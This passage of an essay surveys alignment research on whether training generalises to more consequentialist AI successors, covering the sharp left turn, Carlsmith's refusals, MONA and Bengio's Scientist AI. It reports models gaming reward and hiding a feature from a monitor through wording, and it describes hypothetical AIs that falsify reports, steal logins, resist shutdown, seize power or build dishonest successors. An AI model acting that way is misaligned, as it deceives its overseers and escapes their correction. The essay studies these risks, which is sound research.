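This is reasonable evidence about where a model's ability comes from, but not about which stage of training sets its aims. Suppose a pretrained model writes a falsified project report one time in ten, and further training raises that to nine times in ten. The change takes only 3.2 bits, slightly less than human feedback adds in the proof example, yet it makes a mostly honest model mostly dishonest. Choosing between two aims that a model can already pursue takes very little information. Byrnes similarly describes the later stages as favouring some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others. So pretraining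 could supply nearly all of a model's ability while the last few bits determine what the model uses it for.

Some experimental evidence supports this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes two versions of a model, one given extra training on aligned documents and the other on misaligned documents. The choice of documents affected behaviour on tests close to the training material, but the two versions had similar alignment scores on more realistic chat and agent tests. This is an early result for one model, and it covers only an added set of documents rather than all of pretraining, but it is a reason not to assume that the documents a model is trained on determine how it later acts.

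Commenters asked Byrnes what would count against the argument as RL grows. Byrnes replied that computing power used for RL is the wrong measure, because RL can use more than pretraining did and still leave pretraining's influence largely intact. A decent model trained by RL alone, starting from random weights, would definitely confuse Byrnes, and a decent model whose written reasoning no longer resembled any language probably would. A decent model that did things its pretrained version had practically no chance of doing (a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for example) only might. These tests are useful because they vary how much of a model's behaviour comes from rewarded success, whereas most comparisons between models vary only ability.

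### Selecting for niceness, then for success

Byrnes uses three pie charts to illustrate how each stage of training affects a model's aims. The first shows the model after pretraining. Some of its behaviour is nice and would stay nice if the situation changed. A smaller part is nice only until betrayal is to the model's advantage. The rest is incoherent or bad-tempered. The shares might be 45%, 5% and 50%, to use invented figures.

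RL from human feedback then removes most of the incoherent and bad-tempered behaviour. Raters cannot tell lasting niceness from conditional niceness, because they look the same until there is something to gain from betrayal. Both therefore grow in proportion, lasting niceness to 90% and conditional niceness to 10%. Byrnes thinks this was roughly the state of language models in mid-2024, and that people who found them basically nice were right.

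RL on verifiable tasks rewards success however the model achieves it. In the earlier project example, falsified reports win approval 90% of the time and honest ones 60%. Suppose that conditionally nice behaviour includes falsifying reports whenever that makes approval more likely, and that lastingly nice behaviour never includes it. Each round of selection by success then multiplies the ratio of conditionally nice to lastingly nice behaviour by 1.5. The share of conditionally nice behaviour rises from 10% to 14% after one round and passes 50% after six.

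If better checks made cheating succeed no more often than honest work, the ratio would stay the same. Byrnes accepts that developers can make models more competent while raising the ratio less, for example by fixing faulty training tasks that models can pass by cheating. He doesn't know whether they can avoid raising it at all. Because of instrumental convergence, an AI trained for success always has some reason to cheat if it can do so undetected, for example by sending out a copy of itself to gather money and computing power.

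Byrnes cites users' reports that the reasoning models of 2025 lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Improved results in Anthropic's audits that year suggest that this behavior can be greatly reduced, but a model that is only conditionally nice would also do well in an audit if it saw no real chance to gain by betrayal.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the AI company Goodfire, is more pessimistic about the middle stage. Raters may prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones. In later RL, an AI with something like human empathy might spend time wondering whether solving endless mathematics problems is the best thing to do, and lose out to an AI that just solves them. If so, training can select against lasting niceness even when the model never cheats.

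### Gentle and strong optimisation

RL from human feedback works on language models partly because the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model keeps the changes small. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training follows a simple rule:

new chance of an answer ∝ pretrained chance × e^(reward ÷ β)

If β is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to an answer with a reward of 0. An answer the pretrained model gave once in 100,000 attempts can then become quite common, but one that had a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ remains practically impossible. Byrnes describes this training as "a gentle thumb on the scale" because it picks among things the model already does.

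Byrnes argues that removing the penalty could be dangerous in a powerful RL agent, even if a language model that optimises too hard without it just prints "bean bean bean" and becomes useless. The language model fails this way because its ability came from pretraining, and strong RL destroys that ability. A powerful RL agent would get its ability from the RL itself. A penalty strict enough to keep such an agent near its starting point would stop it from learning to do much at all. Without the penalty, the agent would become capable and use its ability to find flaws in the reward.

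Byrnes is therefore looking for a different kind of reward. Most RL rewards depend only on what an agent does and what happens as a result, so they can't easily distinguish an agent that avoids bad acts from one that avoids getting caught. Byrnes believes the brain has a reward that also responds to what a person is thinking. He thinks the part responsible for compassion and following norms amounts to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, but nobody has yet worked out what those lines are.

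In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees about how much developers would have to replace. Greenblatt expects RL from human feedback, methods for reading a model's internal workings, and methods for limiting the harm a misaligned model can do to carry over straightforwardly to systems more like MuZero. Greenblatt also thinks developers would probably use language models as components of the new systems and would have weak versions before powerful ones. In that case the language-model part might keep its human habits, but the part that chose among plans would still need its own reward. No one can yet run an experiment to settle the disagreement, because the kind of agent Byrnes describes does not exist.

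### The sharp left turn

An older argument for the same conclusion comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that at some point an AI will begin to master fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will fail to keep up. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

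The main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but those apes evolved hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to pass on genes. Their descendants became clever enough to understand genetics and land on the Moon, but they didn't adopt passing on their genes as a goal. They invented condoms, which weakened the link between their desires and reproduction.

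Soares explains the difference by comparing good reasoning to a valley into which minds slide. An AI learns the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans from many different tasks. But these lessons can help with almost any goal, and nothing similar draws an AI towards the goals its developers want it to have.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue goals its operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Everyone concludes that alignment was easy. Then its abilities begin to spread. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because clear thinking helps with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, because shutdown would get in the way of its goal. The growth in ability exposes the problem, but only an AI that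 cares about later outcomes has this reason to resist, so a much more capable system with a firm action-based preference for accepting shutdown would not have it.

The 2026 Goodfire essay compares a mistaken belief with a mistaken desire. If a model wrongly learns that most logarithms begin with a 2, its calculations for a bridge will eventually fail, and it can trace the mistake. If training accidentally teaches the model to enjoy making people dependent on it, the model may notice the desire, but no calculation fails, so it has no automatic reason to get rid of the desire. It will judge the desire by its other desires, which may also be slightly wrong.

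Soares admits that the theory is awkward to test, because an AI before the turn could do well on every alignment measure. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a turn, but he does not specify the levels.

### How much evolution can tell us

The best-known criticism of the analogy is Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argues that humans advanced suddenly because culture removed a limit specific to evolution. An animal's brain might make two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Evolution makes one small change to the genes in that time. Once people could teach their children, passing on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned was enough for culture to advance about 100,000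 times faster than genes. AI developers don't throw away nearly everything their systems learn, so Pope sees no comparable gain for AI from keeping more of it.

Pope also objects that ancient and modern humans are separate systems that learned from different childhoods, not one trained system in two environments. The difference in their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how a single trained AI would behave when it encounters something new.

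These are good reasons not to expect a sudden jump of the same kind. But Pope goes further and says evolution should have no role in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because people can usually explain a past case by some mechanism that doesn't apply exactly to the new one.

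Pope expects alignment methods to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Pope compares eight methods, including RL from human feedback, with eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the advances to disrupt any of the methods catastrophically. But the advances include better ways to divide a computing budget, more efficient arithmetic and a possible replacement for one component of the network. They make models cheaper or more capable without making them choose actions by their outcomes, so they are evidence about the kind of change that worries Byrnes least.

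Byrnes also finds the evolution analogy weak and offers a replacement in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He imagines a designer called Ev who builds human brains 100,000 years ago. She gives people a taste for sweet food and an aversion to pain, checks that they thrive and have children in Africa at that time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people have the same brains and drives, but they also have ice cream, contraception and video games, and they take drugs to change drives they dislike. Without any retraining, they changed their own circumstances until the drives she had tested led to behaviour she had never seen.

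According to Byrnes, this requires the ability to produce new ideas, select the good ones, and build on them without limit. An AI with all three abilities would keep creating situations that its developers had not tested. Byrnes expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run, so the smooth progress that Shah and colleagues assume would not rule it out. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not combine the three abilities to any significant degree, because they had no good way to make their selections permanent.

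### Concepts before goals

Evolution could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models, by contrast, learn what people mean by honesty or harm during pretraining, before developers train them to pursue anything, so later training could attach a goal to a concept that is already there.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) argues the opposite of Soares's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He argues that models learn human values very easily because people write about them constantly. Judging an outcome is also easier than bringing it about. The part of a system that predicts human ratings is often a small addition to a much larger model, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. An AI that is unsure about an unfamiliar outcome can also play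 safe by assuming it is bad. Byrnes, presenting the argument sympathetically, notes that people who have no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one.

If Millidge is right, a successor will understand what people want at least as well as present models do, but it may not care. Soares had already said that a model's correct answers to moral questions are little evidence of whether it cares, and Millidge does not claim to know exactly how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by RL. Millidge also accepts that an AI that optimises against a predicted rating without restraint may find flaws in the rating.

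*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022) argues that if developers manage to give an AI a good goal before its abilities take off, the goal would last, because an AI that cares about a goal will protect it from change. Shallow habits of honesty would still break, as would anything that relied on human feedback. On this view, consequentialism makes reuse easier if the goal is right and much harder if the goal is slightly wrong.

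The essay's evidence is that people still pursue human values even though their powers have grown greatly. Commenters replied that people 500 years ago burned cats for entertainment and would have run the galaxy in ways that horrify modern people. Defenders answered that people then and now might agree after enough reflection, but nobody can check that. Byrnes has a similar worry about fixing a goal in advance. The goal would have to keep its meaning as the AI's understanding of the world repeatedly changed, with no chance of correction, and there is no precedent for that.

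### Where Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works with Soares, also argues that abilities will generalise further than alignment. Byrnes too expects disaster by default but thinks the problem is easier to solve than they do. One reason is that evolution had to shape human behaviour indirectly, by selecting drives that then shaped what people learned to want. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives directly, which leaves only the gap between those drives and what the AI learns to want.

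Byrnes and Yudkowsky also differ on whether a superintelligence would care *only* about outcomes. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting this unless someone finds a way to prevent it, though a commenter disputes that reading. Byrnes thinks an AI could keep other preferences as well. He argues that such an AI could still beat its rivals, since one equal to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could stop anyone from building a competitor. It also need not treat its other preferences as rules to evade, just as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all their intelligence to be one.

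The same commenter was not persuaded, because an agent with a rule and some goals will look for ways to reach the goals without breaking the rule, and will think of these as clever solutions, not loopholes. The AI that is forbidden to falsify a report but takes a reviewer's login does this. Byrnes's best answer is to give the AI preferences about the world, such as a preference that people remain in control throughout, which cover more than a ban on particular acts by the AI.

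Byrnes is more worried that training could produce pure consequentialists, because the systems that score highest may be those that pursue only reward. Byrnes considers this "real and scary" for the usual kinds of RL reward. But if developers can find a reward that avoids this problem, they will have more good outcomes to aim for than Yudkowsky allows. An AI without perfect preferences about the whole future could still lead to a good outcome if it wanted to hand power to some person or institution, or to let people think for a long time about what they want and then accept their decision.

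## The case for keeping successors from becoming fully consequentialist

Byrnes suggests that an AI with imperfect goals might still turn out well, for example by acquiring power and then handing it to someone else, whereas Carlsmith wants AI that never takes power. If developers could get the work they need from AI that never takes power, they would avoid part of the reuse problem by not building the kind of successor on which today's methods are most likely to fail. They would still need methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable, and customers who are content with this kind of AI.

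### Perfect values or reliable refusals

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is partly a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training leaves AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward, and that a superintelligence would take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives, destroying almost everything people value. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He agrees that if an AI's long-term goals are slightly wrong, and it pursues them as hard as it can with nobody able to correct it, the result is probably close to worthless by human standards. He also agrees that current techniques can't produce what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign", an AI whose values are good enough for it to be put in that position.

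Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and does not go "rogue", which includes resisting shutdown or retraining as well as seizing power. He doesn't think they should try to build a sovereign AI with perfect values, because even that AI would take over, since controlling the world would help it do good. The most important factor in preventing rogue behavior is whether the AI turns down harmful options when it has them.

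An AI with an action-based preference against lying checks whether an action it is considering is a lie and, if so, does something else. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells. It would refuse to lie today even if refusing meant it would tell five lies next week. Carlsmith wants instruction-following to work the same way. An AI trying to maximise the number of instructions it obeys over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, but an AI that follows the present instruction would shut down when told to.

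Carlsmith argues that non-consequentialist motivation tolerates more error. In his example, a program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still pick out nearly all the photographs that contain one. If it has to produce the most cat-like image possible, it will search for whatever best fits its odd concept, and the result may not look like a cat at all. Refusing harmful actions is like sorting the photographs. An AI might have learned "schmonesty", Carlsmith's name for a concept that differs from human honesty only in unusual cases. Honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and it can still be reasonable to trust them. Where the AI's concept does go wrong, the AI may act strangely without seeking power.

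Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of an AI's many drives to be open-ended, so that the AI always wants more. Carlsmith replies that wanting power a little is not enough to make an AI seize it, because the AI also weighs how content it is with the best permitted option, how much it dislikes the means it would have to use, and how bad a failed attempt would be. This reply is strongest for AI of middling ability, because a far more capable system would have less reason to fear failure and more means to choose from.

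Carlsmith also points out that present models follow instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a small model's moral outlook can also spread beyond its training examples, though they varied which moral theory the model endorsed and not how it made decisions. Such findings show that refusals can survive unfamiliar situations, but they are much weaker evidence that refusals would survive in a system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal.

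Developers can't check how an AI would behave by giving it a real chance to seize power, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Safe tests also become scarcer as AI becomes more capable. Even a long conversation might be dangerous with a superintelligence good enough at manipulation. Carlsmith still finds relying on the refusals of powerful, poorly understood AI extremely alarming, and hopes to use early systems of this kind to find a better approach quickly.

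### Impure consequentialism

Byrnes reaches a similar position from a more pessimistic starting point. His "impure" consequentialist has preferences about the future but also has other preferences. For example, the AI in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* scores each plan both for paperclips and for whether humans remain in control.

Suppose an AI scores plans on two preferences, making paperclips and keeping humans in control. In this invented example, seizing the world's steel mills scores 1 for paperclips and 0.1 for human control, while buying steel scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the two preferences count equally, buying wins by 0.75 to 0.55. If paperclips count for 80% of the total, seizing the mills wins by 0.82 to 0.66. So the preference for human control must have enough weight to change the choice, and the AI must also recognise a loss of human control when it sees one.

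Byrnes admits that the sketch leaves open how an AI would learn the concept of humans remaining in control, and what it would do where the concept breaks down. It might rate plans that lead into such situations lower, or ask a person. One unimpressed commenter asked Byrnes to write the preference down mathematically for a toy world. Another pointed out that earlier research on corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction or shutdown, had used preferences over whole histories without solving the problem. Moving beyond preferences about final outcomes is therefore not enough on its own.

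*Foom & Doom 2* considers three ways pure consequentialism might win anyway. One is competition between AIs, where caring about anything besides the goal is a handicap. Byrnes points out that any AI with decent aims has this handicap. For example, wanting people to flourish would stop an AI from removing the oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machines from rusting. He answers that an AI that isn't purely consequentialist could still keep rivals from appearing, but this depends on one AI getting far ahead. If many AIs of similar strength competed for years, even a small handicap could matter a lot.

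The competition might also happen inside a single AI, with its goals about the future crowding out its other preferences as it reflects on them. Byrnes says people who expect this often treat "optimization pressure" as an outside force, when it comes from what the AI itself wants. Carlsmith also disputes the argument that a capable AI would drop these other preferences because they are incoherent and leave it open to exploitation, such as paying for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. An AI that refuses to lie can have perfectly consistent preferences at each moment, even if no single goal explains its behaviour over time. Any remaining losses may also be too small to matter, since among people, charm and energy seem to do more for success than immunity to carefully designed bets.

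Both answers assume that the AI has the other preferences to begin with, but Byrnes is most worried by the argument that training on results may remove them. Byrnes is looking for a reward that responds to the AI's thoughts, while Google DeepMind has tried the simpler change of stopping later results from affecting the reward for earlier actions.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the problem of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary RL encourages hacks that take several steps, because it gives early actions credit for rewards that arrive later. The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method changes what each action is trained to maximise:

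ordinary RL: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's judgement of how useful this step will be later

The overseer can be a person, another AI or a slow research process, but it must judge each action without using what happened afterwards. In the project example, suppose an AI steals a reviewer's login and uses it to approve the project. Ordinary RL reinforces the theft because approval follows, while MONA reinforces it only if the overseer thinks stealing the login is a good step. The AI can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

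Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary RL with MONA in three test environments. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

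In another environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers made up the data so that the right decision always matched nationality, but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in its wording. For example, it described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant, whose loan it should accept, than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

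The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before the training, rather than taught by the monitor to hide it. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it.

The last environment was a grid where a simple program had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so a program that planned far enough ahead could block the camera and score with both boxes. With MONA, the program pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, purely short-sighted training worked less well, but they could still find a planning horizon long enough for the program to do the task and too short for it to learn to block the camera.

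These experiments bear on consequentialism more directly than most because both kinds of training began with the same model, used the same rewards, and differed only in whether later rewards could shape earlier actions. But the language model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and each of its tasks had only two steps. The results also concern what training rewards and do not show how a model trained with MONA makes its choices. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might still pursue hacks because of a character it acquired in some other way.

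MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. A falsified report that fools the overseer earns full approval, so the AI still has a reason to make each step look better than it is. The method also fails if the overseer's judgement starts to depend on results again. In one version of the loan task, the researchers judged each rewritten application by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its text, and the copy detected the signal.

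Training an AI with MONA also limits its abilities. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would struggle to learn a move like that, because no overseer would approve of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could still exceed human performance, but they do not recommend it for today's systems. They designed it for AI whose strategies people can no longer judge by their results.

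### An AI that explains and does not act

A more radical proposal is to build AI that has no goals for the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a research plan for a "Scientist AI" that explains events and estimates probabilities. Its world model produces theories that could account for the data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts represent their uncertainty. The system would learn about human behaviour to explain it, without imitating it as a language model does. For example, if people sometimes lie to get projects approved, the Scientist AI should be able to predict those lies without lying itself.

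The Scientist AI design tries to remove any reason for the AI to influence the world. Its training would not depend on what happens after it gives an answer, so it would gain nothing by making a prediction come true. Some predictions could still affect events, as when a forecast changes how people vote. In those cases, developers could ask the AI what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence.

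Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computing power would make the system safer, whereas it makes agents more dangerous. For any question, set of theories and body of data, there is a single correct probability, and the AI best meets its training objective by giving that probability. More computing power brings its answers closer to the correct one. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and real systems would always be approximations.

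Two of the three proposed uses for the Scientist AI are helping scientists in fields such as medicine and acting as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it could estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the chance is too high. In the project example, the agent would submit its report and the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the figures are to be false. The Scientist AI would have no stake in whether the committee approved the project.

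The third use is to help people design more capable AI safely, which Bengio and colleagues consider especially dangerous to attempt with agents. Suppose researchers think a training method is equally likely to produce lasting honesty or honesty that stops when cheating is advantageous. An experiment for which both theories predict the same result won't help them decide. But if a result has a 90% chance under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second, seeing it raises the first theory's probability from 50% to 90%. A Scientist AI could look for experiments like the second, and no part of the process would need an AI with the goal of reaching a particular result.

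Asking a Scientist AI about successors would avoid the risk that a scheming AI sabotages its successor, but it would not supply missing evidence. A Scientist AI that has only seen mildly consequentialist systems may have little to go on when asked about strongly consequentialist ones, and at best it would report that it is uncertain. Byrnes's argument about where competence comes from also raises the question of who would decide what to do with the answers, since running a long project takes more than knowing what the world is like.

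An AI can also fall somewhere between having no goals and being a pure consequentialist. Matt MacDermott, one of Bengio's co-authors, says in *Context dependent consequentialism* that there need not be "a single dial of consequentialism", since a system can be more consequentialist in some ways than in others. An AI could plan many steps ahead in a chess game or a chemistry problem and still leave its own shutdown out of its plans.

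### The nearest permitted route

An AI with long-term goals and a list of forbidden acts may look for the nearest route to its goals that the list allows. Carlsmith treats this as one of the two biggest problems for the approach. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. If developers then forbid it to copy itself to other computers, it may persuade a person to do the copying. The problem applies even to an AI with excellent human morals, if it has enough routes to choose from and one of them breaks none of its rules.

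This kind of search also weakens the comparison with sorting photographs. Nobody chooses the photographs to fool the program, but an AI that wants its project approved may consider many versions of a report and keep whichever does best. Suppose its sense of honesty wrongly accepts one dishonest version in a hundred, and the dishonest versions are the most persuasive. The chance that at least one gets through is 18% if the AI considers 20 dishonest versions, and over 99% if it considers 500. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would face the same problem if an agent could keep revising its plan until the guardrail approved it.

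Carlsmith's main answer is to limit an AI's options as well as its motives. If developers restrict what the AI can access, its refusals only have to hold against the options it has left. Carlsmith also thinks developers could identify many of the worst acts in advance and use other AIs to help find gaps in the instructions. They might also tell the AI to behave corrigibly in general, so that it applies the purpose of the rules to cases nobody listed. The preference Byrnes proposes giving an AI, for humans to remain in control, serves a similar purpose, since it counts against persuading someone to copy the AI out of the building as well as against the AI copying itself.

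The other big problem is how much weight to give the restraint. An absolute ban would hold however much an AI stood to gain, but Carlsmith thinks absolute bans would work badly. If every report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing something that counts as false, an AI that puts avoiding falsehood before everything else will never file a report. If the penalty for a falsehood is 0.5, the same risk lowers the expected value of filing by only 0.0005, so the AI files the report. Carlsmith therefore prefers strong but finite restraints. But high enough stakes can outweigh any finite restraint, and the stakes of taking over the world would be very high for any AI with long-term goals.

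### A successor that falsifies

An AI may also fail to pass an action-based preference on to its successor. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* compares two AIs. One wants more people to be alive, so it has a reason to build a successor that wants the same. The other objects only to committing murder personally, and a successor without that objection might help it reach its other goals.

The same thing can happen with project approval. The AI subtracts 0.5 from any plan in which it falsifies a report. Now suppose it can also build a successor to write the report:

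| Plan | Chance of approval | Penalty | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an honest report | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Write a falsified report | 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Build a successor that writes an honest report | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Build a successor that writes a falsified report | 90% | 0 | 0.9 |

The AI never falsifies anything, and it chooses the last plan. Tests of its own honesty would not have revealed the problem. This is especially serious for bootstrapping, which relies on each generation to help build the next.

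Giving the AI a preference about how it builds successors can solve this for a single report. If it also loses 0.5 for building a successor that falsifies, the last plan is worth only 0.4. But a successor may write many reports. Over 100 projects, a falsifying successor gets 90 approvals and an honest one gets 60, so a single penalty of 0.5 doesn't change which one the AI prefers to build.

Developers could apply the penalty to every report the successor falsifies. The falsifying successor would then be worth 40 (90 − 50), and the AI would build the honest one. But the AI would then care how many falsified reports appear in the future, which is a preference about outcomes. It would have a reason to keep control of its successor, or to stop people from retraining the successor in a way that might make it less honest.

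A rule that applies when the AI builds its successor avoids this. The AI refuses to build any system that it expects to falsify reports, but does not try to control what happens afterwards. The rule must also require the successor to have the same rule, or an honest successor could build a dishonest one. It must tolerate some doubt, because an AI that had to be certain of its successor's honesty would never build one. But if the rule allowed a 5% risk of dishonesty, that risk might recur each time an AI built a successor.

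Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the inheritance problem, because building a successor that resists correction is itself a kind of rogue behaviour, and a method that prevents the other kinds would plausibly prevent this one. Byrnes similarly argues that building an uncontrolled successor would score badly on whether humans remain in control, whoever does the controlling, so the AI would not choose to do it, though it might do so by accident. Byrnes also suggests that people already have a notion of responsibility that covers what they build. Someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot did the killing.

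Greenblatt argues that an AI with real integrity would not look for loopholes of this sort. If people asked it to build an honest successor, it would try to do so or tell them it wouldn't. The commenter accepts that this would be enough, but doubts that anyone knows how to create integrity that lasts as an AI becomes more intelligent and has more options. They mostly agree about what a trustworthy AI would do, but disagree about whether developers can make one and whether good test results would show that they had.

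### What customers will want

Many customers will want AI that can work alone for months and get results. Carlsmith thinks this is the best reason to expect AI with long-term goals, since developers will create such goals on purpose. An AI instructed to make money over ten years has a reason to avoid being shut down in that time. A plan to keep successors from becoming fully consequentialist therefore cannot depend on giving every AI motives that never favour gaining power.

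But Carlsmith sees some room to choose how consequentialist successors become. Companies may want results within a few years, but few will pay for an AI that cares about the state of distant galaxies in a billion years. Many jobs, including monitoring other AIs and much alignment research, may not need long-term goals at all. Where an AI does pursue a long-term result, it could do so only because its instructions require it, much as a kind person may work hard to save a child's life because that is the kind thing to do. Copies with different instructions would then have different goals, and each would drop its goal when its instructions changed. Customers also want AI that does what they tell it, so commercial pressure may favour obedience as well as results.

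The technical proposals fit this market less well. Under MONA, an overseer would have to judge each decision in a year-long project before seeing how it turned out, and Byrnes's earlier objection that the overseer may not know enough applies here. A company could improve its overseers by keeping those whose approved plans made the most money, but that would let results back into the training. A Scientist AI would be tempting to turn into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues explain that doing so would be simple. A user would ask how to achieve a goal, follow the answer, report what happened, and ask again. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose guardrails, security measures and laws.

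The incentive to ignore such safeguards would be very strong. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and warn that competition between companies and between countries already favours more autonomous systems. Byrnes doubts that a safer kind of AI would solve the problem. He expects that if language models did reach human level, they would invent the more dangerous kind, unless they were wiser or better at cooperating than people. Even if one AI refused to build dangerous successors, another developer could use one that did not.

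Bengio and colleagues conclude that only global coordination can end this competition, and they hope countries will agree on limits more easily if safer AI already provides many of the benefits. Safer AI seems most likely to provide them in areas such as medical research, where people could do a lot with good answers. It is harder to see what a Scientist AI would offer a customer who wants an AI to run a company for a year.

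## Does greater ability bring more consequentialism?

Gillen and Barnett (2024) argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that any AI able to do hard, novel science will be approximately consequentialist. Developers could then not avoid consequentialism just by refusing to supply it to customers, as they could in principle if customers were its only source. Gillen and Barnett also expect useful alignment research to be hard, novel science. If both claims are right, bootstrapping faces a problem at its first step, because an AI able to do the research would already have the property that the research is supposed to make safe.

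### From hard science to consequentialism

Gillen and Barnett have in mind projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or a cure for cancer. Only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions would succeed. The work requires many different skills and raises obstacles that nobody has met before. The people who commission it can therefore describe only the result they want. For cancer, the result might be a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

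An AI that succeeds must be able to recognise which actions lead to the result, and it can't have memorised a response to every obstacle. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each of which can go wrong in 10 ways, and the right response depends on everything that has gone wrong so far. Preparing in advance would mean covering 10²⁰ possible histories, while an AI that responds to problems as they arise has only 20 to solve. Training should therefore favour an AI that keeps the result in mind and works out each step as it goes. Those steps may have nothing in common except that they lead to the result, so the result is the best guide to what the AI will do next. If it has got past a hundred obstacles on the way to some goal, it will probably get past another of the same kind.

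Gillen and Barnett define a consequentialist goal as one whose success depends on the AI's actions only through the state of the world they lead to:

P(success | final state, earlier actions) = P(success | final state)

In the project example, an AI that wants only approval has succeeded once the committee approves, whatever was in the report. A constraint on actions works the other way round:

P(constraint kept | earlier actions, final state) = P(constraint kept | earlier actions)

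Anyone who knows how the AI wrote the report knows whether it falsified anything, and the committee's decision adds no information.

An AI can have both kinds of goal, and Gillen and Barnett do not claim that a capable one would pursue results by any means necessary. They compare it to people, who often give up but are consequentialist enough to have reshaped the world. But they doubt that simple constraints would work. An AI banned from making false statements could still mislead people with true ones. A ban on manipulation covers more, but the natural test for manipulation is whether the other person ended up with less accurate beliefs, which is an outcome. So developers who close loopholes in an AI's action-based preferences may turn those preferences into preferences about outcomes. This happened in the earlier example, where a penalty for every report a successor falsified gave the AI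 a reason to control its successor.

### Goals that end with the task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* offers a way to accept much of this argument without its alarming conclusion. The essay calls a system goal-directed if its parts work together towards some end and it adapts when circumstances change. For example, a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever when it hears a note will probably walk six steps if it starts six steps away, and it may find its way round an obstacle. Language models also fit the definition reasonably well. Given a prompt, a model works towards helping the user, and if a piece of code fails, it tries another.

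The usual stories of AI takeover also assume that the AI has preferences about the world that stay the same in every context and extend beyond the task at hand, and that it plans in order to satisfy them. The rat's behaviour in the laboratory gives no reason to think it has such preferences, however cleverly it reaches the lever.

Gillen and Barnett's argument about obstacles supports the first property much better than the second. An AI that meets 20 surprises during a project has to keep its goal until the project ends, but it need not care about the same result in its next project, or about anything else that happens afterwards. This is more reassuring for a week of experiments than for a ten-year project.

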